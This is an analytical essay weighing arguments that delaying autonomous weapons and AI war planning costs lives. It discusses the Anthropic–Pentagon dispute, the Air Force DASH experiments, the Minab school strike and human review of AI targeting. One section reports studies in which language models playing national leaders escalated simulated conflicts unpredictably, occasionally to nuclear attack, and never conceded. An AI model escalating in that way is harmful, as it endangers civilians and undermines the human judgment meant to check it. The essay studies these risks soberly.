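Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the most careful version of the argument in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He points out that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, revenge or frustration, and that a century and a half of humanitarian law hasn't stopped them. A robot doesn't get angry, doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, and may one day have better sensors than a person. If robots could follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, he writes, this "could result in a moral requirement" to use them.

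Arkin (2015) supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons, with research continuing until it can determine whether the weapons would benefit civilians. He says he wouldn't oppose a ban if they turned out not to. He doesn't accuse anyone of killing people by delaying the weapons. He had tested his own software only in simulation, and he called the work "baby-steps". Even after a moratorium, he would confine the weapons to narrow missions, such as guarding a fixed perimeter, with soldiers alongside and a way for people to override them.

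The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan argued against delaying autonomous weapons in a 2015 New York Times essay, excerpted in HotAir's *Robot weapons*. He noted that many AI researchers want self-driving cars on the road soon because people make poor split-second decisions. He then asked how many soldiers "might die waiting" for a person to approve what a computer could start instantly. He cited the philosopher B. J. Strawser, who holds that leaders must protect soldiers engaged in a justified act as far as possible, so long as the protection doesn't interfere with their ability to act justly. Kaplan inferred that we are morally obliged to use any AI weapon that can do a dangerous job in a person's place.

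Kaplan's version leaves out Strawser's condition, which covers most of what the two sides dispute. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen explains that Strawser himself thought the objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to override the duty to protect soldiers. Riesen disagrees, but he doesn't claim that armies should use the weapons all things considered. He opposes a ban for now and wants research to continue.

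In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, warns that restrictions on autonomous weapons are likely to put additional lives at risk. He expects these weapons to misidentify fewer targets, use smaller explosives and end wars sooner. When he commanded patrols over northern Iraq, he ordered attacks with inert bombs on air defences that the Iraqi military had placed beside protected sites. Those attacks show how accuracy can spare civilians, but people chose the targets. He also argues that autonomous weapons can't be indiscriminate because by definition they select their targets, but a weapon can select the wrong ones.

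### Soldiers and civilians

For road safety, the total number of deaths is a reasonable first measure, because nearly everyone gains from fewer crashes. In war, each side is trying to kill some of the people involved, so "lives saved" can only mean the lives of particular groups. Kaplan asked about an army's own soldiers, while Arkin is concerned with civilians.

Saving soldiers and sparing civilians can conflict. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 shots in a year and an officer has to approve each one. Six soldiers die because of the wait for her approval, but she also stops 12 shots that would each have killed a civilian. Removing her would save the six soldiers and kill the 12 civilians. Six is the answer to Kaplan's question, but it is incomplete because it leaves out the civilians. A government may owe more to soldiers it has sent into danger than to strangers, but to justify removing her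 it would have to defend counting one soldier as worth more than two civilians.

Robots can sometimes ease the conflict between protecting soldiers and protecting civilians, because a robot can move closer and risk being shot while it finds out who is there. Riesen adds that it could use non-lethal force where trying to do so would be too dangerous for soldiers. He mentions John Canning's proposal for machines that target weapons instead of people, so that a frightened civilian holding a gun might be disarmed instead of killed. Robots ease the conflict best when no soldiers depend on them. Arkin wants soldiers beside the robot, and they are exposed if it holds its fire until it is certain. Deciding how certain it must be therefore means weighing the soldiers' safety against the civilians'.

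How many soldiers' lives an autonomous weapon saves also depends on what it replaces. Pilots who fly armed drones from a base in Nevada are already about as safe as they can be. Riesen accepts this, and extends Strawser's principle to cover psychological harm and guilt. On that extended principle, an autonomous weapon that only matched the average human-controlled one would be worth having, because fewer young people would have to kill, and designers, companies and regulators would share the blame for mistakes. That may benefit the drone crew, but the family of a civilian killed by mistake will see little difference between blame spread thinly over a company and the responsibility gap.

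### What anyone has measured

Deptula gives no error rates to support his claim about misidentification. There seems to be no public count of mistakes per engagement for any autonomous weapon, and no comparable count for soldiers doing the same job. Robotaxi crashes produce police reports and insurance claims, but after an air strike, the side that fired often can't reach the site and has reasons not to investigate closely.

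A laboratory accuracy figure wouldn't settle the matter either, because the proportion of mistakes depends on who is present. Suppose a weapon recognises 95 per cent of fighters, mistakes 5 per cent of civilians for fighters, and meets 200 people in each of two places.

| | Fighters present | Civilians present | Fighters targeted | Civilians targeted | Civilians as a share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
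| Trench line | 180 | 20 | 171 | 1 | 0.6% |
| City street | 20 | 180 | 19 | 9 | 32% |

The same weapon, with the same accuracy, is wrong in fewer than 1 in 100 shots on the trench line and about 1 in 3 on the street. Soldiers would also make more mistakes on the street, so a fair comparison needs their error rates there.

An enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. Fighters who learn which features a weapon detects will hide those features or add them to other things. If half the fighters on the street escape recognition, the weapon targets about 10 of them and the same nine civilians, so nearly half of its targets are civilians. Years of testing couldn't rule this out, because the enemy would be adapting to the weapon that had passed the tests. Paul Scharre, then at the Pentagon, listed enemy adaptation in 2011 alongside poor communications, civilians on the battlefield and malfunctions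 as reasons why autonomous systems might meet unforeseen situations. Waymo can keep its cars out of the snow, but war tends to push a system outside its operating domain.

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials on six projects had identified risks in using them in the field. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

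These answers are weak evidence that the weapons are dangerous. They cover only ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. But a team that doesn't monitor a weapon after deployment can't find out whether it is safer than soldiers. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that is supposed to help had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April.

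Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, made a cost-of-delay argument in January 2026, when he said that the risks to national security of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), however, thinks responsible practices help the military adopt AI faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. That is plausible, since commanders are unlikely to use a weapon they don't trust, but GAO didn't measure speed or safety in its review.

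### Mistakes by people and by machines

Arkin's favourite evidence is human failure, and one of his examples is the cruiser Vincennes. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its radar had correctly recorded the plane climbing on a commercial route, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain believed it was a fighter. Arkin attributes the mistake to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe.

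Software reading the same data might not have made that mistake. It might still have fired, depending on its rules, because the plane was approaching a warship in combat and hadn't answered its warnings. The ship's equipment also contributed to the mistake. Its large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out from successive altitude readings during a gunfight.

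During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Both times, the system had classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crews, trained to trust it, didn't stop the engagement. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties in that campaign, while Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots defended. If a system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in 41,000 flights, almost half the number of real attacks.

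The Vincennes crew misread largely correct data, and the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, so neither case compares a machine alone with a person alone. Citing only the Vincennes can make people look less reliable than machines, and citing only the Patriot cases can give the opposite impression.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) draws his conclusion from his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

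He thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. Despite that memory, he wants AI to inform the decision and a person to make it. He believes close combat requires a judgment about intent that computers can't make. For example, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

Ramos's story supports the part of the argument about advice better than the part about judgment. His judgment failed that day even though he had every advantage he could have asked for. But a machine that received the same intercepts and sniper reports would probably have fired too, because all the evidence pointed to the wrong place. The story is a reason to want better information, but it isn't evidence about whether a person or a machine would use that information better.

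### Force that is easier to use

Even if autonomous weapons proved more accurate than soldiers, they would save civilians only if they replaced attacks that soldiers now make. Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, raises the possibility that governments may instead fight more often, because autonomous weapons keep an army's own people out of danger and so make it politically easier to go to war.

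The arithmetic is the same as for robotaxis that add trips. Suppose 100 air strikes with crewed aircraft kill 50 civilians, and autonomous weapons kill 80 per cent fewer per strike. If autonomous weapons replace those 100 strikes, 10 civilians die. If the army launches 500 strikes because each is cheap and puts no pilot at risk, 50 die, as many as with crewed aircraft. If it launches 800, 80 die.

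Riesen replies that the worry applies equally to drones and to any other technology that makes fighting safer. He adds that how far safer wars lead to more wars is an empirical question, and that critics have offered little evidence on it. Both points are fair against a ban that singles out autonomous weapons. They help the cost-of-delay argument less, because its defenders need the replacement premise to be true. If nobody knows whether it is, their estimate of lives saved is unsupported.

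Deptula expects the extra capability to save lives by deterring attacks and shortening wars. That may happen, and unlike an extra taxi trip, an extra strike may stop an attack on somebody else. But an enemy can buy autonomous weapons too, and then the war may not end any sooner. Deptula also warns that Russia and China are making progress with these weapons, which suggests that a lasting advantage isn't guaranteed.

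### Whether a person has to decide

The responsibility premise is in some ways stronger in war than on the roads. A council that keeps robotaxis out allows crashes that other people cause, whereas an army kills civilians itself. If two weapons would achieve the same result and the army picks the one that kills more bystanders, it has done harm. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. Jakob Kellenberger, a former president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, suggested in 2011 that a commander might therefore have to consider robots if they would cause fewer civilian casualties for the same military advantage.

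Asaro, who quotes Kellenberger, denies that this permits a machine to act alone. He bases his argument on what the law requires of soldiers. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and Red Cross guidelines set out three tests for this. The civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. A woman who shoots at soldiers committing an unlawful attack on her family could meet the first two tests, but the guidelines don't count this kind of self-defence as taking part in the war. To apply the guidelines, somebody has to understand what she is doing and why.

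Asaro compares automated killing to a trial decided by a computer. We wouldn't accept a computer in place of the judge and jury even if it made fewer mistakes, because the accused has a right to have people consider the case. He therefore holds that a person must review any automated decision to kill, even if the system is "measurably better than human performance". A machine that distinguishes civilians from fighters better than soldiers do can advise them, so an army could have its accuracy while people still make the decision. This answers most of the cost-of-delay argument without disputing that the machine is safer.

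One difficulty for Asaro is that if the reviewer's vetoes do more harm than good, he has to say that the extra civilian deaths are worth accepting. Another is that review takes time. He insists that the reviewer have enough time, training and information, since someone who merely approves a stream of targets "may be no better than an automaton". The delay does almost no harm when officers have watched a building for days before striking it, but it may do the harm Kaplan feared when soldiers are under fire.

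In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller rejects arguments that make human judgment essential to killing. He argues that machines don't decide anything but carry out rules people gave them, so whenever an autonomous weapon kills, a person has decided what sort of target it should attack. It also isn't new for people to attack without knowing exactly whom or what they are attacking. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and soldiers have long fired into areas where they only suspect an enemy.

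He also thinks critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, when real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased. He is right to demand a comparison with real people, which the safety premise requires. But he then says it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obey the law better than soldiers ever have. That is a forecast, and no one can be responsible today for withholding a weapon that may work later.

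*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that the objection rests on a machine taking over a role that had depended on human judgment, whether or not the machine decides as people do. I think the torpedo example would be enough if autonomous weapons stayed at sea, where there are few bystanders to judge. But on a city street, the person who set the weapon's rules last month hasn't considered the particular woman defending her family.

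Heller would require human certification instead of human control over each attack. That proposal depends entirely on testing, and GAO's review gives little reason to think the Pentagon is ready for it.

*Crimes of Dispassion* raises another objection to Arkin's hope that calm machines will kill fewer people than angry soldiers, which is that systematic violence marked colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Much of that killing didn't depend on anyone losing his temper. Soldiers have sometimes refused to carry out such orders, but an army may be reluctant to let robots refuse, a problem Arkin lists among the arguments he has to answer. A robot that couldn't refuse would spare civilians only when its commanders wanted it to.

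### Incoming missiles

The cost-of-delay argument is strongest where a person can't act in time. Suppose a ship's last defence is a gun that can hit missiles only within two kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about seven seconds, and one at 900 metres a second takes just over two. If several arrive together, no officer can approve each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx gun therefore searches for missiles, tracks them and fires by itself, and Deptula notes that Israel's Iron Dome also has a fully autonomous mode.

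The argument's premises hold up better for defence against incoming missiles than anywhere else in war. A person would fire too late or not at all, so an automated system can do better without being very accurate. Its targets are objects rather than people, usually in open sky or over open water, and engineers can test it by firing real missiles at it on a range. It shoots only at what is coming towards it, so making it cheaper doesn't directly produce more attacks, though a government that feels well protected might take more risks. A navy that sends sailors within range of missiles owes them a working defence.

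A navy can fail its sailors by leaving an automated defence switched off. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark in the Gulf and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx, an automated anti-missile gun, was on standby. The standby setting may not have caused the deaths, because the ship's own structure may have blocked the gun's line of fire. The following year, when captains in the Gulf had good reason to fear waiting too long, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner there.

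Some of the strongest critics of autonomous weapons accept this exception. Asaro says that treaty negotiators could debate exempting defences against ballistic missiles, and Ramos allows that autonomy may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. The cost-of-delay argument is therefore most convincing for the systems that the fewest people oppose, and it doesn't extend easily to other weapons. The advocacy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that the military is now using AI in a much wider range of operations than those earlier, more confined systems covered, and urges Congress to require a minimum of human involvement.

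People still make decisions in missile defence, but earlier. In a US Army War College Press monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that policy should define human judgment throughout an engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. For a Patriot battery, that would include deciding when to switch on automatic fire and what it may shoot at. A commander could allow it against ballistic missiles and still require a person's approval for anything that flies like an aircraft. That rule would have protected the airmen who died in 2003 only if the system had classified their aircraft correctly. Before a war, engineers can test how often it does so by flying friendly aircraft past it.

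## The argument applied to war planning

Engineers can test a Patriot battery before a war by flying friendly aircraft past it, but nobody can fight the war beforehand to find out which plan would lead to fewer deaths. The cost-of-delay argument still applies to war plans in one form. If an AI's plans reliably lead to fewer deaths than those of a commander's staff, a commander who rejects one and follows her staff sends people to deaths she could have avoided. She has the system and overrides it, so her position is closer to the Tupolev captain's than to a city council's.

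The claim is hard to dispute as a conditional. We would blame a commander who ignored a better plan because a junior officer had written it, and disliking software is no better a reason. But it is hard to know whether the AI's plans do lead to fewer deaths.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American officials came close to making this argument in early 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

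Officials did say these limits endangered troops. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on 26 February that agreeing to the department's terms would keep Anthropic from "potentially putting our warfighters at risk", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The next day President Trump wrote, without the "potentially", that the company's selfishness was "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk, our Troops in danger", as Breaking Defense reported.

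Anthropic also appealed to soldiers' lives, replying that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that it would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. It said it had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had already told Pete Hegseth that the limits had never stopped the Pentagon's work or caused a problem for anyone in the field, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

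Trump assumed the safety premise in his accusation and Amodei denied it in his reply, but neither man estimated how many lives were at stake. Parnell said that the Pentagon had no interest in either of the uses that Anthropic refused. If that was true, the limits could not have been causing deaths at the time. The officials had a better argument about the future, when a supplier might refuse something in an emergency. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. The cost-of-delay argument is strongest in this kind of case, but Michael's question assumed that Claude could help stop the missiles.

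Neither limit covered war planning. The United States began its campaign against Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's post, and its commanders used Claude to help choose targets.

In March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from their systems within 180 days. A federal court in California set aside one designation in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, under a different law, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might stop Claude from doing national-security work. The judges ruled on the Pentagon's legal powers and did not decide whether any soldier had been in more danger.

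When the Pentagon removed Claude, it was itself withholding a system that its commanders were using. If Claude had been saving lives, removing it would have led to more deaths unless another model could replace it. In May the department raised the number of companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. If their models do the work as well as Claude, neither Anthropic's limits nor the Pentagon's ban leads to many more deaths.

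### Machine-drafted plans in Las Vegas

The best measurements of AI planning come from the US Air Force, which ran three experiments called DASH in Las Vegas in 2025. Each covered a small part of battle planning. In the second, seven teams of programmers, six of them from companies, had two weeks to build a tool that matches weapons to targets. The third covered whole courses of action, the short plans a commander chooses from. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after an attack on their base, and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

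| | Staff alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: options and time | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
| Third experiment: time for courses of action | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute |
| Third experiment: share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

Accounts of the plans' quality in the second experiment differ. Henley's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that a general on the team said not all of the machine's plans were viable. Both can be true, since officers also draft plans that wouldn't work. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes one of the software's mistakes, choosing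 a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

Mistakes like that are hard to spot in a long list. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time before a possible fix. At that rate, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid, and an officer under time pressure would have to find them.

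The third experiment has the most striking result, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several reasons for caution, most of them from Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme. The Air Force deliberately took the officers outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the data and spreadsheets so that its software could read them. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for real operations.

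The Air Force graded the plans itself. Neither Breaking Defense nor Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* names the graders, gives the number of plans they graded or mentions whether they knew which ones came from a machine. The Air Force is paying for the programme and wants it to succeed, so graders who knew might have been unintentionally generous.

The 97 per cent is also the score of the best tool, and the best of several scores tends to be partly luck. If six tools each produced valid plans 90 per cent of the time and graders marked 30 plans from each, the highest score would be 97 per cent or better about 70 per cent of the time. But such luck can't explain a gap as wide as 97 to 48, so the best tool very probably did beat tired people at an unfamiliar task.

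The Las Vegas results fall short of the safety premise because a valid plan is one that could work, and nobody there counted deaths. A plan can account for the range of every missile and still kill more people than a clumsier one. In May 2026 the Air Force joined three such tools into one process, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team did five or six tasks in the time one used to take. Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way but that early trends showed faster decisions. He also wants future experiments to pose problems with "no perfect answer", according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Graders will then have to do more than check whether a plan could work.

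### Language models in simulated conflicts

Graders marked the Las Vegas plans without an enemy responding to them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had copies of a model act for eight fictional nations over several rounds. In each round, the nations chose from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tried escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

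Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders in nuclear crises. All-out nuclear attack was rare but did happen. No model ever gave way to its opponent. At most, they reduced the violence.

Neither experiment shows how human leaders would have done in the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and how the researchers set up the game.

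A more aggressive move doesn't always lead to more deaths, since firmness can deter an attack. These were also general-purpose models playing a game in which nobody dies, and a military would presumably instruct and test its own tools differently. But the games are a reason not to assume that software that plans airstrikes well will also recommend stopping when it should.

### A thousand targets in a day

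The Iran campaign was the first large test of AI planning tools in an American war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It used Claude through the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. The pace was more than double that at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces made 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

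A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If checking each target took one person an hour, the first day's list would have needed 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Central Command may have had that many, and some targets had probably been on file for years. But the speed also bears on the replacement premise, because the number of strikes would have stayed the same if software had simply taken over the staff's work. More than doubling the pace may shorten a war or add to its deaths, and the number of targets isn't enough to tell which.

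The clearest claim that AI saved lives in the campaign came from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who was in a good position to know as head of Air Force Special Operations Command. He credited an AI tool with having "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). To work out how many lives that saved, we would have to estimate what the crews would have done without the tool.

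On that same first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* puts the toll at 123 children, citing a Bloomberg report on an internal Pentagon inquiry, and at more than 150 people in all, citing a UN-backed fact-finding mission. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry, so its findings are known only through officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

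According to those officials, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as one. Satellite images had shown the walls, separate entrances and playground for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The administration's order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some Central Command personnel also relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

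Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. The public reporting doesn't establish that Maven or Claude picked out the school, or that either failed at something it was built to do. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said people kept the final decision on what to attack. The reporting does establish that officers used AI to plan a very fast campaign. According to the officials, some officers trusted it to catch errors that it missed.

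Minab shows that delay can save lives in war planning, since a few more hours might have let somebody look at the playground. The cost-of-delay argument counts the people who die while a commander waits, but it leaves out people who die because the commander didn't have to wait, as happened at Minab. The case doesn't show that software plans worse than people, because officers without any AI would have read the same out-of-date entry.

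The strike is also an argument for AI that checks targets for errors. After the strike became public, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag signs that it is wrong. A working version in February might have prevented the strike on the school. An army that had such a tool and did not use it would be seriously at fault.

The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. That finding is about the United States and doesn't depend on what the software did.

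### The Chinese ship

Keating describes CNN's account, published on 18 September 2026, of an incident during the Iran war. The American military was preparing to board a Chinese ship that it believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and the intelligence report was "entirely false". Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

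It isn't known how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. The software may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have misread an accurate summary. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question their data, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

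Whoever stopped the boarding may have prevented a war, but the benefit of that veto is as hard to quantify as that of Petrov's. The Chinese crew might have let the Americans aboard, and the Americans would then have found ordinary cargo, apologized and left. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses had told Congress a few days earlier that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions. Human checking did work in this case, but only after the planes had taken off.

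### What driving has and planning lacks

Waymo's safety record is measured in crashes per mile. War planning has no obvious equivalent of a mile. Suppose one campaign kills 50 civilians in 1,000 strikes and another kills 120 in 4,000. The second is safer per strike, at 3 deaths per 100 instead of 5, but it kills 70 more people. Dividing by days of war or territory gained would produce other rankings, and each would favor a different kind of plan.

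Drivers also make millions of similar trips, while a commander may plan a handful of large operations in her career. Suppose that deaths in comparable operations vary so widely that their standard deviation equals their average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that AI plans reduced deaths by 20 per cent, researchers would need nearly 400 operations that followed AI plans and as many that followed plans by human staff. Even if the AI plans halved deaths, researchers would need more than 60 of each.

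When a commander rejects a plan, nobody sees how it would have turned out. The bail researchers could get around this problem because some judges released almost everyone, but there is no comparable group of commanders who carry out nearly every machine-drafted plan against the same enemy.

An enemy, unlike the road, adapts to plans as he does to weapons. If he can buy a similar model, he can use it to predict what his opponent is likely to do. A plan that won 50 exercises may then fail because he expects it. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that adversaries may think and use technology differently (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

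Planners also lack an agreed way to compare plans. They have to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' and deaths now against deaths later, and decide how many lives an objective is worth. Software that ranks plans relies on some answer to each of these questions, even if nobody specified one.

### Two plans for the same month

A hypothetical case shows how much these choices matter. A commander has two plans. Plan A would kill an estimated 200 people this month and Plan B an estimated 400, but Plan B would lead to a shorter war. After this month, 100 people would die each month the war continues, half of them her own soldiers and half civilians. For simplicity, the example excludes enemy soldiers' deaths.

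| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers killed this month | 150 | 100 |
| Civilians killed this month | 50 | 300 |
| Further months of war | 6 | 2 |
| Deaths in those months | 600 | 200 |
| Total deaths | 800 | 600 |
| Own soldiers, in total | 450 | 200 |
| Civilians, in total | 350 | 400 |

Software recommends plan A if it is set to minimise this month's deaths or civilian deaths, and plan B if it is set to minimise total deaths or the deaths of the commander's own soldiers. All four recommendations are based on the same forecasts, so better forecasting wouldn't make them agree.

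The total depends on how much plan B shortens the war:

200 extra deaths this month ÷ 100 deaths a month = 2 months

Fewer people die in total under plan B if it shortens the war by more than two months, and more die if it shortens the war by less. Leaders have often misjudged the length of a war by far more than that.

Suppose that the software recommends plan B, forecasting 600 deaths, but the commander chooses plan A and 800 people die. A critic could accuse her of causing 200 extra deaths, but that figure relies on a forecast for a plan that was never carried out. If the enemy had held out for four months under plan B instead of the forecast two, 800 people would have died under that plan too. The commander might also have chosen plan A to protect civilians, knowing that more of her soldiers would probably die. Her critic would then be disagreeing with her values rather than correcting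 a mistake.

### The premises in four settings

| Premise | Robotaxis | Aircraft collision avoidance | Autonomous weapons | War plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Strong evidence on injuries from one company, in its operating domain; too few miles to settle deaths | Strong: thorough tests and reconstructed accidents | Plausible against incoming missiles; no public error rates for attacks on people | Exercises test whether plans could work, not how many people they kill |
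| Replacement | Partial, because of empty miles and extra trips | Nearly complete, since the system acts only when a crash is close | Doubtful if cheaper attacks lead to more of them | Doubtful, since faster planning can mean more strikes |
| Responsibility | Officials owe a justification, but drivers cause the crashes | Strong when a crew ignores a clear rule and a simulation shows the result | Stronger than on the roads, because the army does the killing | The army does the killing, but nobody can show what the rejected plan would have cost |
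| Balance | Rare shared failures and lost jobs are hard to weigh | Known costs are small | Escalation, and killing without anyone's judgment | Escalation, and errors that spread from one database to many targets |

The safety premise is strongest for collision avoidance, because it deals with one short event that engineers can reconstruct. It is weakest for war plans, even though the machine far outperformed people in the Air Force's experiment.

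### If human plans are untested too

Defenders of AI planning can reply that nobody has tested human plans either, so requiring proof only for AI plans looks like prejudice. No general staff publishes the average number of deaths its plans cause, and the officers in Las Vegas produced valid plans less than half the time.

The reply is right that we shouldn't presume human plans are better. A commander who rejects a plan unread because a machine drafted it has no better grounds than one who accepts it unread. But if we don't know how many people the human plan or the machine's plan would kill, we can't say that rejecting the machine's plan sent people to avoidable deaths.

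Following whichever plan has the lowest forecast of deaths, as a defender might then suggest, would favor the side that writes more plans. Forecasts contain errors, so that side will usually have the lowest forecast even if its plans are no better. Suppose that every possible plan would lead to 300 deaths, and that forecasts vary around that number with a standard deviation of 60. If the staff writes three plans, as in the second Las Vegas experiment, the lowest forecast will average about 249 deaths. If the software writes ten, its lowest will average about 208. The AI's best plan would then appear to save 41 lives, even though 300 people would die under either plan.

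Statisticians can correct for this if they know how large the forecasting errors are. That takes a record of past forecasts and results, which both kinds of planner lack.

A human staff has the advantage that the commander can question it. She can ask an officer why he expects the enemy to retreat, and learn something from his hesitation. A language model can also give reasons, but its explanation may be fluent without reflecting how it produced the plan. If every headquarters uses the same model, it can also repeat one error in all of them, as happened when a bad update affected Waymo's fleet, while separate staffs will make different mistakes.

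### Evidence that would support the claim

An army could start by recording both plans before it acts, each with a forecast of deaths and of the war's length. That would stop critics and commanders from remembering the rejected plan as better or worse than it was. After a few dozen operations, analysts could check whether the AI's forecasts tend to be too low, and by how much. They could check only the plans that commanders carried out, which are probably the ones that looked soundest, because the rejected plans would have no results.

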